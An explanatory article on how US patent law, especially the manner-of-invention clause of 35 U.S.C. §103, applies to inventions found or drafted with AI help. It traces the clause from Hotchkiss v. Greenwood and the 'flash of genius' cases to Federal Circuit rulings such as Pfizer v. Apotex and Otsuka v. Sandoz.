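# Patents on AI-Assisted Inventions and the Manner-of-Invention Clause of Section 103

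## What a US patent requires, and where AI enters

A United States patent is a property right that lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention it covers. In exchange, the public gets a written account of how to make and use the invention. The right lasts from the grant until 20 years after the application's filing date. Examination usually takes a little over two years, which leaves about 17 or 18 years of protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law* (2024). In fiscal year 2023, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received nearly 600,000 applications for utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers machines, materials and processes, and granted more than 300,000.

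People now use generative AI to look for inventions and draft these applications. The last sentence of section 103 of title 35, the part of the federal code that holds patent law, seems on a first reading to make that harmless: "Patentability shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made." Congress enacted this manner-of-invention clause in 1952 to end the idea that an invention must come from a flash of creative genius.

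The manner-of-invention clause is the second of Section 103's two sentences, and the first sets a single requirement, nonobviousness. The revisers' note in the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter* explains the clause as a rule about patentability "as to this requirement", so it makes no difference whether an invention came from long toil or a flash of genius. The enacted words are broader than the note because they refer to patentability in general, which includes several other requirements, each with its own section of the statute.

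### Claims

Those requirements apply to claims, the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what the owner may exclude others from doing. The USPTO's *Nonprovisional (Utility) Patent Application Filing Guide* (2023) tells applicants to write each claim as a single sentence, however many parts it has. The pages before the claims (background, drawings, detailed description) explain the invention, but the claims fix the scope of protection. Inventors in the early nineteenth century began adding them so that courts would not throw out their patents as too vague, and Congress formalized the practice in 1870, as WIPO's *Overview of the patent system* recounts. (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.)

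A claim can stand alone or build on an earlier one. Suppose claim 1 of a patent covers a paint additive containing substances A and B, and claim 2 covers the additive of claim 1 with A and B in a ratio of three to one. Claim 2 includes every limit in claim 1 and adds another, so it covers less but is harder to invalidate. If a rival finds an old paint with equal parts of A and B, that defeats claim 1, but claim 2 may survive.

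The U.S. Code's *Patentability of Inventions* chapter uses "claimed invention" to mean the subject matter that a claim defines. Whether a person invented it is therefore a separate question for each claim, and the answer can differ between claims in the same patent.

### The requirements

A claim that fails any one of the following requirements is unpatentable, and usually invalid if the USPTO has already granted the patent.

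A US patent requires an inventor. Section 101 allows a patent for "whoever invents or discovers" an eligible kind of thing, and section 100(f) defines the inventor as the "individual" who did so, or the individuals collectively if several people did it jointly. Under section 115, the application must name the inventor, and each inventor must ordinarily sign an oath or declaration of belief that they are an original inventor of something claimed. A willful false statement in it can bring a fine or up to five years in prison. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an "individual" is a human being, so an application cannot list an AI system as the inventor. To be an inventor, a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Joint inventors need not have worked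 together, contributed equally or contributed to every claim.

The claim must also cover something eligible for a patent. Section 101 lists processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter, along with improvements to them, which together include almost anything people make. The Supreme Court has made three exceptions: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Einstein could not have patented E = mc², an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026), and nobody can patent a wild plant just for finding it first. Section 101 also requires an invention to be useful, but this is easy to show and few disputes about AI depend on it.

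Section 102 requires novelty, which means that the claimed invention must not already be in the prior art. Prior art is mostly what was publicly available before the application's effective filing date, such as earlier patents, printed publications, and products on sale or in public use. It also includes other inventors' earlier applications that were not yet public on that date but were later published or granted. The effective filing date is usually the day the applicant filed, or the date of an earlier application if the applicant properly relies on one. Inventors have a one-year grace period for their own disclosures, so a chemist who describes her mixture at a conference in March can still file the following January.

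A claim can be new and still fail section 103's nonobviousness requirement. The section bars a patent if, given the prior art, the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the effective filing date. This person is a legal fiction whose standpoint the examiner or judge adopts when assessing the claim. An invention may be obvious, for instance, because it differs only slightly from what came before or combines known elements in a predictable way. Courts had refused patents for "lack of invention" since at least 1850, but the statute tested only novelty and utility until 1952, when Congress expressly added obviousness as a third test, as the Supreme Court explained in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966, reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare).

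Finally, Section 112 of the U.S. patent statute, titled *Specification*, requires the application to include a written description full and clear enough that a person skilled in the field could make and use the invention. The inventor must also describe the best way she has in mind to carry it out. The claims must be definite enough that a competitor can tell what the patent covers.

An examiner judges novelty and nonobviousness by comparing the claim with the prior art, eligibility by considering what kind of thing the claim covers, and adequate description by reading the application. Inventorship depends instead on what someone was thinking, which may not be evident from the finished claim.

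### Who applies them

If a USPTO examiner rejects the claims, the applicant can appeal to the agency's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, whose Appeals Division handles such cases, as WIPO's *United States Patent and Trademark Office* describes. An applicant who loses there can either appeal directly to the Federal Circuit, which accepts no new evidence, or file a civil suit in the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Virginia, which does accept new evidence. vLex's *Government Entities in the Patent System*, a treatise chapter, describes the suit as slower and generally more expensive. The loser of that suit can still appeal to the Federal Circuit. Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the inventor on two applications, sued in Virginia, lost, and lost again on appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case.

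A patent can still be invalidated after it is granted. When an owner sues for infringement in a federal trial court, the defendant may argue that the patent fails any of the requirements above except the duty to disclose the best way of carrying out the invention, which Congress removed as a defense in 2011. The International Trade Commission hears similar disputes over imported goods. Anyone other than the owner can also ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel claims through inter partes review, which is cheaper. That review covers only novelty and nonobviousness, so a challenger who thinks that no human invented the claimed invention must use another route. Appeals from the trial courts, the commission and the board all go to the Federal Circuit, so one ruling from that court can settle a point of patent law for the whole country.

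Inventorship is scrutinized most closely late in this sequence, if at all. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) confirms that examiners generally presume the people named on an application are its true inventors. If an application names a human chemist, the examiner will therefore ordinarily not ask what her software did, but a defendant with millions of dollars at stake in a later lawsuit has good reason to ask.

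The 2025 guidance also treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies one standard of inventorship to all inventions. It directs examiners but does not bind courts. As of mid-November 2026, judges had not yet ruled on its approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

### Finding an invention and writing it up

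In this process, AI can help find the invention and help write the application, two uses that people often confuse. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) lists drug discovery, chip design and materials research among the fields where AI agents now take an active part. On writing applications, Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI drafts to human ones in blind comparisons.

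The two uses raise different legal problems. An inventor who worked everything out at the bench and then had a model draft the application has no special difficulty about who conceived the invention, but she does have to worry about whether the description is accurate and complete. Someone who took the whole idea from a model and then hired a careful human attorney has to worry about conception instead. The phrase "AI invention" adds to the confusion because WIPO and others also use it for inventions in AI technology itself, such as a new model or algorithm, which a person can make without any help from AI.

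An invention found using AI is AI-assisted if a human conceived it, and AI-generated if the complete idea came from the system and no human meets the test of conception. These labels are legal conclusions, and the amount of computing involved doesn't determine which one applies. A model might run for a month on a problem and the chemist still supply the decisive idea, or it might produce the complete idea in ten seconds.

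Ryan Abbott (2019), a law professor and one of the attorneys seeking patents for the output of Thaler's system, proposed a broader definition in a comment to the USPTO. He would count an invention as AI-generated whenever the AI would qualify as an inventor if it were a natural person, even if a human is a co-inventor. The narrower definition excludes inventions with a human co-inventor. It is more useful under current US law, because a machine cannot be a co-inventor and the legal question is therefore whether some human qualifies as an inventor.

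Abbott's comment also describes how much users' roles vary. Some users make an inventive contribution in how they construct their instructions. Others pick one solution from many outputs, which may take judgment, or none if the right answer is plain. Still others only ask the system to solve a problem. Abbott compares them to a person who tells a colleague to solve a problem, which does not usually make that person an inventor.

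### An invented example: paint that does not freeze

In a hypothetical case, a chemist at a paint company wants an additive that keeps paint from freezing. She arrives at a mixture of known ingredients in a particular ratio and claims that mixture in a patent application. The three versions of this case have the same mixture, prior art and filing date, and differ only in how she arrived at the mixture.

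In version 1, the chemist specifies the ingredients and ratio of the mixture herself. She then gives her notes to a language model, which writes the description and the claims but contributes nothing to the mixture.

In version 2 she starts without a mixture in mind. She gives a model the constraints that the additive has to satisfy, and it generates 40 candidates. She chooses three and tests them in the laboratory. She then changes the proportions of one and claims the altered mixture.

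In version 3, she types only the goal, which is an additive that keeps paint from freezing. The model names one mixture and gives the ratio. She makes the mixture exactly as described, and it works when she tests it.

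## From the "flash of creative genius" to the 1952 statute

The rule Congress wrote into section 103 in 1952 began with a lawsuit about door knobs. John Hotchkiss and two partners held an 1841 patent on knobs of potter's clay or porcelain. Each knob had a cavity that widened toward the bottom, like a dovetail joint, and molten metal poured into it hardened into a screw that could not pull out. The patent's owners sued M. Greenwood & Co. in Ohio. The firm offered evidence that people in Connecticut had already fastened metal knobs the same way. The owners replied that nobody had fastened a clay knob that way before, that it took "skill and thought and invention" to make the two materials hold, and that the new knob was better and cheaper.

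The trial judge told the jury that the patent was void if the knob only substituted one material for another and took no more skill than that of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* decision (1851) upheld him. Lawyers often describe the case as asking whether a clay door knob was an invention, but Federico, in *Commentary on the New Patent Act*, points out that clay knobs were old too. The patentees had put an old material into an old shape. (P. J. Federico was a Patent Office official who helped draft the 1952 Act.)

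The Court called such an improvement "the work of the skilful mechanic, not that of the inventor." A judge could apply that sentence by comparing the knob with what ordinary mechanics already knew how to make, or by asking whether the patentee had thought like an inventor or a mechanic. Courts after 1851 called the missing quality "invention", which did not settle which reading was right. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the justices had admitted by 1891 that no definition of the word gave much help in deciding a case.

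### The cigar lighter

The phrase "flash of creative genius" comes from a case about cigar lighters for cars. Early lighters had a heating element on a cable, which wound back onto a spring drum. In 1921, an inventor named Morris patented a cordless type with a removable plug. The driver pushed the plug into its socket, held it there until it seemed hot enough, then pulled it out and lit the cigar. Holding it in too long could burn out the coil. H. E. Mead, who applied for his patent in 1927, added a thermostat. The driver turned the knob and let go. When the coil was hot, the thermostat released a latch and a spring moved the plug to its "off" position.

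Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether Mead's patent was valid. Judge Learned Hand upheld it for the Second Circuit in *Automatic Devices Corp. v. Cuno Engineering Corp.* (1941). He thought the lighter was beyond "the limited imagination of the ordinary skilled person".

The Supreme Court reversed him that November. Justice William O. Douglas (1941), in *Cuno Engineering Corp. v. Automatic Devices Corp*, found thermostats in older patents for a flat iron, a coffee cooker and a toaster. He also found one in an electric cigar lighter, for which an inventor named Copeland had applied four months before Mead. In Copeland's device the smoker pushed the cigar itself into a tube against the coil. Mead had therefore put Copeland's automatic circuit into Morris's removable plug. Douglas conceded that the combination was new and useful, but held that it took no more ingenuity than one would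 expect of a skilled mechanic. Restating the rule from *Hotchkiss*, he wrote that a new device "must reveal the flash of creative genius, not merely the skill of the calling."

The opinion does not discuss how Mead came to think of a thermostat. Douglas reached his result by comparing the lighter with earlier devices, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone reached the same result in a separate opinion without mentioning genius. In Douglas's wording, too, the device has to reveal the flash. In the next paragraph, however, Douglas doubted that Mead's own "skill in making this contribution reached the level of inventive genius" that the Constitution allows Congress to reward, and a reader who expected a test of inventors could take this as one.

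### Why laboratories worried

Some judges were already applying such a test. A comment in the Fordham Law Review, *The "Flash of Genius" Standard of Patentable Invention* (1944), traces it to a line of Second Circuit decisions that began six years before *Cuno*. In a 1935 chemical case, the court accepted that trial and error had produced many valuable discoveries but held that a patent required more than patient experiment. A year later it refused to protect results reached by working through combinations of old elements, and wanted something more personal to the inventor. In 1940 it contrasted "sudden flashes of genius" with intelligent, persistent experiments, which it held did not amount to invention.

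After *Cuno*, Hand followed the Supreme Court's lead in *Picard v. United Aircraft* (1942), where his court struck down a patent because it reflected only "the slow but inevitable progress of an industry through trial and error". The Fordham comment concluded that, at least in that court, an inventor's mental process now decided the outcome. An inventor could patent an advance that came in a flash, but not the same advance reached by deliberate experiment.

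Justice Joseph Story had taken the opposite view in 1825, holding that it made no difference whether an invention came "by accident or by long laborious thought, or by an instantaneous flash of mind".

The new test was awkward for companies that relied on laboratory teams to invent by trying one variation after another. The Seventh Circuit objected in 1943 that "nearly all advance is made in laboratories" and that discoveries there come from trial and error. One New York trial judge expected the test to be difficult to apply to ideas from research laboratories. Another recalled an old definition of genius as an infinite capacity for taking pains.

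Judge Jerome Frank, who sat with Hand in *Picard*, suspected that only a tiny percentage of inventions would pass Hand's test if impartial experts applied it. He also argued that even if inventors would go on inventing without patents, patents may still be needed "as a lure for investors" to pay for turning inventions into products. That argument applies as much to an invention from a laboratory as to one from a lone genius, and arguably more, since the laboratory's invention is more likely to have needed outside money.

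The Sixth Circuit, however, read *Cuno* as requiring only the usual showing of more than mechanical skill. An inventor's chances therefore depended partly on where the lawsuit took place.

### Drafting the clause

President Roosevelt appointed the National Patent Planning Commission to study the patent system in December 1941, a month after *Cuno*. Its first report, *American patent system* (1943), urged Congress to make patentability depend "objectively" on what an invention contributed to "the advancement of the art" (meaning its technical field), not on how the invention was made. The Fordham comment read this recommendation as aimed mainly at the Second Circuit's line of cases and at *Cuno*.

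Members of Congress introduced versions of this language for the rest of the decade. Victor Edwards's 1958 study for a Senate subcommittee, *Efforts to Establish a Statutory Standard of Invention*, reprints them in order. The wording changed with almost every version.

| Text | What decides patentability | What does not count | Limited to one requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's report, 1943 | Contribution to the advancement of the art | "the nature of the process" | No |
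| House bills of 1945, 1948 and 1949 | Contribution to the advancement of the art | "the nature of the mental process" | No |
| Preliminary draft, February 1950 | Contribution to the advancement of the art | "the nature of the mental processes" | Yes, "as to this condition" |
| H.R. 9133, July 1950 | Contribution to the art | "the manner" of accomplishing it | Yes, "as to this condition" |
| H.R. 3760, April 1951, and the 1952 Act | Not stated in this sentence | "the manner in which the invention was made" | No |

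The bills of the 1940s did not become law, but the hearings on them explain some of these changes. Giles Rich, who spoke for the New York Patent Law Association in 1948, wanted to strike the words "objectively" and "subjectively" because "the more you think about them the less clear they are." His association still supported the idea behind them, and told the subcommittee in 1949 that the test should be the result, not "what went on in the man's mind" when he created it.

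That year, the Aircraft Industries Association proposed a different change, replacing "nature of the mental process" with "manner", because it feared that courts would take too narrow a view of the acts that can lead to an invention. The drafters adopted "manner" in July 1950. The manner in which an invention was made includes what someone did at the bench, in what order and with what equipment, as well as what they thought. It also includes a search by an AI model, even though that search is not the inventor's mental process.

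The proposals also had critics. The American Patent Law Association argued that an inventor's real achievement is sometimes identifying the problem, after which the solution may look easy, and that a rule against considering the mental process would exclude that achievement from consideration. The Justice Department objected to the other half of the sentence, warning that if "contribution to the advancement of the art" meant only that an improvement was useful, people could patent things that were obvious to anyone in the field.

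The preliminary draft of 1950 partly met the Justice Department's objection by opening with a new sentence that refused patents for obvious subject matter. It kept the contribution test as a second paragraph, but the bill of April 1951 dropped that paragraph and left only the refusal. At the hearings that June, I. J. Fellner, who managed a company's patent department, asked the bill's sponsor, Representative Joseph Bryson, what the deletion meant. Fellner had liked the contribution test because it let a device's value and the trade's readiness to accept it serve as evidence of invention. Bryson replied that he did not think the deletion repealed that idea, and he agreed that the remaining sentence was broad enough to include it.

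Bryson's answer is hard to reconcile with the text. The surviving sentence identifies something that cannot count against an invention, but it gives no credit for usefulness, sales, or the way the inventor worked.

The committee reports of 1952 are little help with the clause. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Revision of Title 35, United States Code* (1952) has two paragraphs on section 103, both about the obviousness sentence, which the committee wanted for "uniformity and definiteness". The revisers' note on long toil and flashes of genius, which both chambers printed as an appendix to their reports, explains the clause. The laboratories had worried about the toil, but the note treats both routes alike, so an inventor with a sudden insight is no better or worse off than one who ran experiments for ten years.

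The Senate passed the bill on July 4, 1952, with almost no discussion. Senator Leverett Saltonstall asked whether it changed the law or only codified it. Senator Pat McCarran answered that it codified the law, but then put a written statement into the record acknowledging some changes. President Truman signed the bill on July 19.

Federico, who wrote his commentary soon after the Act took effect, believed that Congress wanted to do more than restate existing law. He thought it hoped to moderate the strictest decisions of the previous dozen years, though not to change radically how much of an advance a patent required, and he cited the manner-of-invention clause as a sign of that attitude. As indirect evidence, he pointed out that the drafters had chosen moderate wording when harsher models were available, and that the "great departures" the committees wanted to minimize had all been toward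 strictness. He conceded that the printed record contained no explicit command to the courts, and he warned that some of the views in the commentary were his own.

### An early reading: *Fisch v. Gould*

Most judges did not see the change of attitude that Federico hoped for. Edwards listed 28 decisions up to 1957 that treated the test of invention as unchanged and seven that treated it as changed. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, moved quickly on the narrower question of the flash of genius. In 1953 it reviewed a ruling that a button was unpatentable for lack of such a flash, and declined to decide what remained of the flash-of-genius test. By 1956 it considered that test no longer valid.

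Judge McLaughlin (1957) explained the court's reasoning a year later in *Fisch v. Gould*. The patent covered a way of making corset stays. Peter Seckel had melted together two plastics that do not mix and extruded them into thin strips of parallel fibers that could bend repeatedly without breaking. The trial judge found this obvious, mainly because of an earlier patent that combined two such plastics to imitate pearl. But that product was decorative and brittle, and its makers had no interest in flexible strips.

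The defendants relied more heavily on a trade practice called purging, in which workers cleaned an extruder by pushing the old plastic out with the new. Witnesses had seen fibers in the waste, but they had also seen that the waste was spongy and pimply and fell apart. One manufacturer had warned its customers against mixing the two materials. McLaughlin called the purging evidence flimsy and upheld the patent.

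He wrote that Congress had directed the clause "especially to the elimination of the meaning" that some opinions had given to the phrase "flash of creative genius". In his view, Congress had codified sound patent law and rescued it from a "dangerously attractive phrase". *Fisch* is good evidence of how judges understood the clause at the time, but the clause did not decide the case. The trial judge had not held Seckel's working methods against him, although he had remarked that the process was "no giant stride". Seckel's patent survived because nobody had shown that the earlier plastics made his strips obvious.

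### A test the Supreme Court said it never adopted

The Supreme Court did not take up the 1952 Act until *Graham*, a case about a clamp for plows. Most of the opinion explains how to decide whether an invention is obvious. The Court also thought it apparent that Congress meant the last sentence of section 103 to abolish "the test it believed this Court announced" in *Cuno*. The word "believed" is deliberate, because a footnote denies that the Court had ever announced such a test.

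According to the footnote, some writers and lower courts had read the phrase as a reference to inventors' frame of mind, which the Court had not intended. The footnote describes Douglas's words as a "rhetorical embellishment" of language that went back to 1833. Earlier opinions had spoken of "inventive genius", "intuitive genius" and a "flash of thought", all meaning only that a patent requires more than the ordinary skill of the field. The device had to show the flash. A decade earlier, Federico had similarly suggested that the phrase might have been a "rhetorical flourish".

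The footnote is persuasive about how the Court decided *Cuno*, since Douglas compared devices throughout, but less so about what he wrote, because it leaves out his remark about the level of Mead's own skill. It also fails to address much of the problem, because the Second Circuit had been rejecting inventions made through patient experiment since 1935. Congress therefore had a practice to end even if the Supreme Court had never endorsed it.

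Congress and the Court disagreed over whether an inventor's mental process had ever been part of the test for "invention", the forerunner of nonobviousness, but they agreed that it had no place there after 1952. Which side was right about 1941 therefore matters little to the reach of the clause. Everyone in this history, from Story to Rich, assumed that a person had made the invention and argued about whether it mattered how. This history supports a rule about how courts measure an advance over the prior art, but gives little support to a rule about who must have made that advance.

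Such a rule protects the chemist in version 2 of the paint example, who had a model generate 40 candidates and then tested three. Her work looks much like the trial and error that the Second Circuit refused to reward, and under that court's approach she might have lost her patent for that reason alone. Under the 1952 statute, a court must ask whether her mixture was obvious, and the 40 candidates are not in themselves a reason to refuse a patent.

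The best evidence for a broader reading of the clause is its drafting history. Both 1950 texts limited the clause to "this condition", meaning the requirement that later became nonobviousness. The 1951 bill left those words out, and Congress enacted the clause without them. A lawyer could argue that the omission extended the clause to every requirement of patentability.

The argument for reading the clause more broadly is weak, though not frivolous. The revisers' note still limited the clause to "this requirement" after those words were removed from the text, and neither Edwards nor Federico mentions any plan to widen it. The 1952 Act also denied a patent to anyone who "did not himself invent the subject matter sought to be patented". If the clause had applied to every requirement, a person who copied someone else's work could have argued that copying was just the manner in which the invention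 was made.

In *Graham*, the Court also concluded that Congress had not changed the general level of innovation required for a patent, though Federico had hoped for a more lenient standard. The clause removed one reason for refusing patents without lowering that level, so an obvious mixture is still unpatentable even if finding it took years of work.

### The wording since 2011

Congress rewrote section 103 in the America Invents Act of 2011, which gave priority to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. The new text applies to applications with an effective filing date of March 16, 2013, or later. Congress changed only one word in the manner-of-invention clause, replacing "negatived" with "negated", which means the same thing.

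The first sentence changed more. The 1952 version asked whether "the subject matter sought to be patented" would have been obvious "at the time the invention was made". The current version asks whether the "claimed invention" would have been obvious before its effective filing date. An inventor could sometimes keep a publication from counting against her under the old rule by proving that she had made her invention before it appeared, but that proof no longer helps.

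Congress also removed two subsections that it had added to section 103 after 1952. One contained special rules for biotechnological processes. The other kept certain earlier work by colleagues and research partners from counting against an applicant, and Congress moved a version of it to section 102. Congress also removed the paragraph of section 102 about a person who "did not himself invent". Federico had called that paragraph "perhaps unnecessary" in the 1950s because section 101 reserved patents for "whoever invents", as it still does. The manner-of-invention clause is now the only part of section 103 that mentions the making of the invention.

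## How courts have applied the clause to routine work, luck and long searches

The Federal Circuit has interpreted the manner-of-invention clause mainly in cases about drugs and chemicals, which are often discovered by trial and error.

### Following a published paper

The Federal Circuit's *Life Tech., Inc. v. Clontech Labs., Inc.* (2000) concerned reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies messenger RNA into DNA. The natural version also destroys the RNA it is copying, and Michael Kotewicz and Gary Gerard wanted a version that only made the copy. For several years they tried without success to find and remove the part of the molecule that destroyed the RNA.

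In 1986 other researchers published a computer comparison of protein sequences suggesting that the destructive part of the enzyme was at one end. Kotewicz and Gerard doubted it, because earlier work pointed to the other end and such comparisons were still new. They ran experiments mainly to rule out the paper's suggestion. The experiments worked, and by December the two had the enzyme they wanted.

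The inventors gave the patent examiner the paper but never mentioned that it had led them to the enzyme. The examiner rejected their claims as obvious several times before accepting that nobody would have expected the paper's suggestion to succeed. When the inventors' company, Life Technologies, sued a competitor, a trial judge in Maryland ruled that failing to disclose the paper's role was inequitable conduct, a breach of the duty of candor that makes a patent unenforceable.

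The Federal Circuit reversed. It reasoned that the examiner had to decide what the paper would have taught a person of ordinary skill, and that how the inventors had used the paper did not affect that question. Referring to the clause, the court said their route was "expressly made irrelevant to patentability by statute", whether they had read everything in print or worked in complete isolation. The trial judge had also thought that people who succeeded by following the paper could not honestly call their success unexpected. The court called that hindsight, since it treats the inventors' success as proof that others would have predicted it.

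The appeal was about candor, so the court did not decide whether the enzyme was obvious. Its reading of the clause was still necessary to the result, because the inventors' silence was harmless only if how they reached the invention did not matter. The court also explained why an inventor's conduct is a poor guide to obviousness. Inventors often use both research and insight to innovate, whereas a 1985 decision the court quoted describes the ordinary worker as someone who thinks along conventional lines and does not set out to innovate, "whether by systematic research or by extraordinary insights".

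### A project that took a few months

*Otsuka Pharm. Co., Ltd. v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2012) applied the rule to obviousness. Otsuka had a patent on aripiprazole (Abilify), a schizophrenia drug. Generic manufacturers argued that a chemist could have reached it by modifying any of three related compounds already in print. The Federal Circuit asked whether an ordinary chemist would have chosen one of them as a starting point, and then whether the prior art gave a reason to make the necessary changes with a reasonable expectation of success.

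The manufacturers failed at both steps. An older Otsuka patent covered about nine trillion compounds in the same family and listed schizophrenia among many possible uses, but there was no public evidence that any of them was a potent antipsychotic with few side effects. One of the three, OPC-4392, had reached human trials, but its antipsychotic action was weak, and people who took five milligrams felt too ill to do their daily work. Turning it into aripiprazole would also have required three changes to the molecule.

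To show that these changes were easy, the manufacturers pointed to Otsuka's own project, which they said had taken only a few months. Judge Lourie answered that "the inventor's own path itself never leads to a conclusion of obviousness", citing the clause and *Life Technologies*. Obviousness depends on the path an ordinary worker would have followed, judging by the prior art. This also seems right as a matter of evidence, because a project may go quickly if the step was easy or if the team was unusually good or guessed well.

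### An unexpected reaction

Courts treat luck the same way. The Federal Circuit's *Millennium Pharmaceuticals v. Sandoz Inc* (2017) concerned bortezomib, a cancer drug that broke down quickly in liquid. According to the opinion, a team at Millennium and its predecessor company tried about 20 formulations and found none stable enough to transport and store. Freeze-drying the drug with mannitol, a sugar alcohol, solved the problem. The two reacted to form a new compound, and even Sandoz, the challenger, accepted that this result was unexpected.

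The trial judge held the compound obvious, partly because it was the "natural result" of freeze-drying those two ingredients together. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* reports that the Federal Circuit disagreed and repeated Lourie's sentence about the inventor's own path. The reaction may have been inevitable once someone combined the ingredients, but an ordinary worker had no reason to predict it. The National Law Review's summary of the decision adds that such a worker would have avoided altering the drug chemically, for fear of disturbing its properties.

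### Routine testing of a refrigerant

The invention in the Federal Circuit's *Honeywell Int'l Inc. v. Mexichem Amanco Holding S.A. De C.V.* (2017) was a mixture for air conditioners that combined a refrigerant, HFO-1234yf, with a type of lubricant called PAG. A Japanese patent already disclosed the refrigerant, and other documents paired PAG lubricants with a different family of refrigerants. Honeywell offered evidence that people in the field distrusted both ingredients, because refrigerants like this one were known to be reactive and unstable, and PAG lubricants absorb water. It also offered evidence that the two were unexpectedly stable together.

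The Patent Trial and Appeal Board accepted that nobody could predict how a given refrigerant would react with a given lubricant, but it still rejected the claims. It reasoned that a skilled worker would have had no more reason to expect failure than success, so she would have tried the combination and found it by "mere routine testing". It also dismissed the mixture's stability as an inherent property of a known refrigerant.

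The Federal Circuit vacated this decision. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Criticizes PTAB Reliance On Routine Testing* (2017) quotes the main passages, which Lourie also wrote. The Board had reversed the burden of proof. Honeywell did not have to show that people expected failure, because the examiner had to show a reason to combine the ingredients and a reasonable expectation of success. Unpredictable results favor the patent. Lourie added, as "a further point", that the clause "was enacted to ensure that routine experimentation does not necessarily preclude patentability".

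The word "necessarily" allows routine experimentation to count against patentability sometimes. The clause applies less clearly here than in *Otsuka*, because the Board had described what an ordinary worker would do and had not held the habits of Honeywell's own chemists against them. The Board's mistake was to treat a test's success as obvious when its outcome was unknown. The court sent the case back to the Board without holding that the mixture was patentable.

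### When routine testing did count

The strongest case on the other side is the Federal Circuit's *Pfizer, Inc. v. Apotex, Inc.* (2007). Pfizer already had a patent on the blood-pressure drug amlodipine and on its salts in general. Manufacturers often combine a drug with an acid to make a salt that the body absorbs better. Pfizer's first choice, the maleate salt, broke down in tablets and stuck to the tablet-making machinery. In April 1984 James Wells, a Pfizer manager, proposed trying other salts, eventually seven. His colleagues tested them for stability, stickiness and other properties, and by October he had recommended the besylate salt. Pfizer patented it and sold it as Norvasc.

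Apotex, a generic manufacturer, argued that the salt was obvious. The trial judge upheld the patent, but the Federal Circuit reversed. Chief Judge Michel found that the prior art pointed clearly to besylate:

- A 1977 article listed the 53 acid components that approved drugs already used. Besylate appeared in only 0.25% of drugs, but 40 of the 53 appeared in fewer than 1%, so its rarity meant little.
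- Several earlier patents recommended besylate or related salts for properties such as solubility and stability, and one used besylate with a compound from the same chemical class as amlodipine.
- The maleate salt broke down because of a double bond in its structure, which gave a chemist a reason to choose a component without one. Besylate lacks that bond.

Pfizer objected that nobody could be sure of a salt's properties before making it, and that its scientists had found this one by trial and error. Michel agreed about the uncertainty, but held that obviousness requires only a reasonable expectation of success, not a guarantee. Otherwise, he reasoned, every new salt would deserve a patent just because someone had to test it.

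On trial and error, Michel wrote that the court had "not ignored" the clause, and he quoted three decisions by the Federal Circuit's predecessor that criticized "routine experimentation" as a reason for refusing patents. He thought Pfizer's testing was relevant because the prior art had supplied the method and predicted the result, so Pfizer only had to confirm it. He distinguished this from using trial and error to discover a new compound when the prior art gives no reason to make it or no reasonable expectation that it will work.

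The full court denied Pfizer's request to rehear the case, with three of its twelve judges dissenting. The blog Patent Baristas excerpted the dissents. Judge Newman accused the panel of using the skill of these particular inventors to defeat their own patent. Judge Rader thought the reliance on routine testing "clearly" violated the clause. He warned that the decision cast doubt on countless patents, because many, perhaps most, drugs come from routine screening. Judge Lourie, dissenting on other grounds, thought the panel should have deferred to the trial judge's findings of fact and given more weight to the salt's practical advantages.

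The criticism of the panel's evidence has some merit. To show what an ordinary chemist would have expected, Michel relied partly on Wells's testimony that he himself had expected besylate to work. An inventor can be a useful witness about what his field knew, but his own expectations may reflect more than ordinary skill. Michel also cited a 1946 decision which held that a result obtained by experiment involves no invention unless it is unexpected and superior, a view close to the attitude Congress wrote the clause to end. The outcome is still defensible, because the published list and the earlier patents support it without the testimony or the 1946 decision.

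Rader's warning about drug screening is less persuasive, because Michel's reasoning applies to a screening program only if the prior art had already given chemists good reason to expect the result.

### The inventor's route and the ordinary worker's routine

The generic manufacturers in *Otsuka* relied on *Pfizer*, which was decided five years earlier. Lourie, who wrote *Otsuka*, distinguished *Pfizer* on its facts rather than treating it as a mistake. In *Pfizer* the prior art had narrowed the choices to a few and predicted the result, while in *Otsuka* it had done neither.

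The decisions are consistent if one distinguishes the inventor's experiments from those of a person of ordinary skill. The clause rules out only arguments about the inventor's own experiments. Obviousness often depends on which experiments a person of ordinary skill would have run routinely. Those experiments are hypothetical, so a court has to reconstruct them from the prior art.

*In re Fay* (1965), one of the older decisions that Michel quoted, had already explained this. Before routine experimentation can defeat a patent, someone must determine whether the experiments came within the teachings of the prior art, and once that is settled, calling them "routine" adds nothing to the analysis.

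A challenger who relies on routine testing must therefore show that an ordinary worker would have had a reason to run the tests and a reasonable expectation that they would succeed. The fact that the tests were routine does not by itself establish that expectation, because a person can follow a standard procedure without any idea what the result will be, as the Board described in *Honeywell*.

Judges can still disagree about how much expectation is enough. Less than three months after *Honeywell*, a divided Federal Circuit panel struck down Merck's patent on a process for making a drug compound. Terrot, Rodkey and Ferrill (2017) report in *Process Discoverable by "Merely Ordinary Experimentation" Rendered Obvious* that the majority affirmed the trial judge's finding that the claimed steps were discoverable by routine experimentation.

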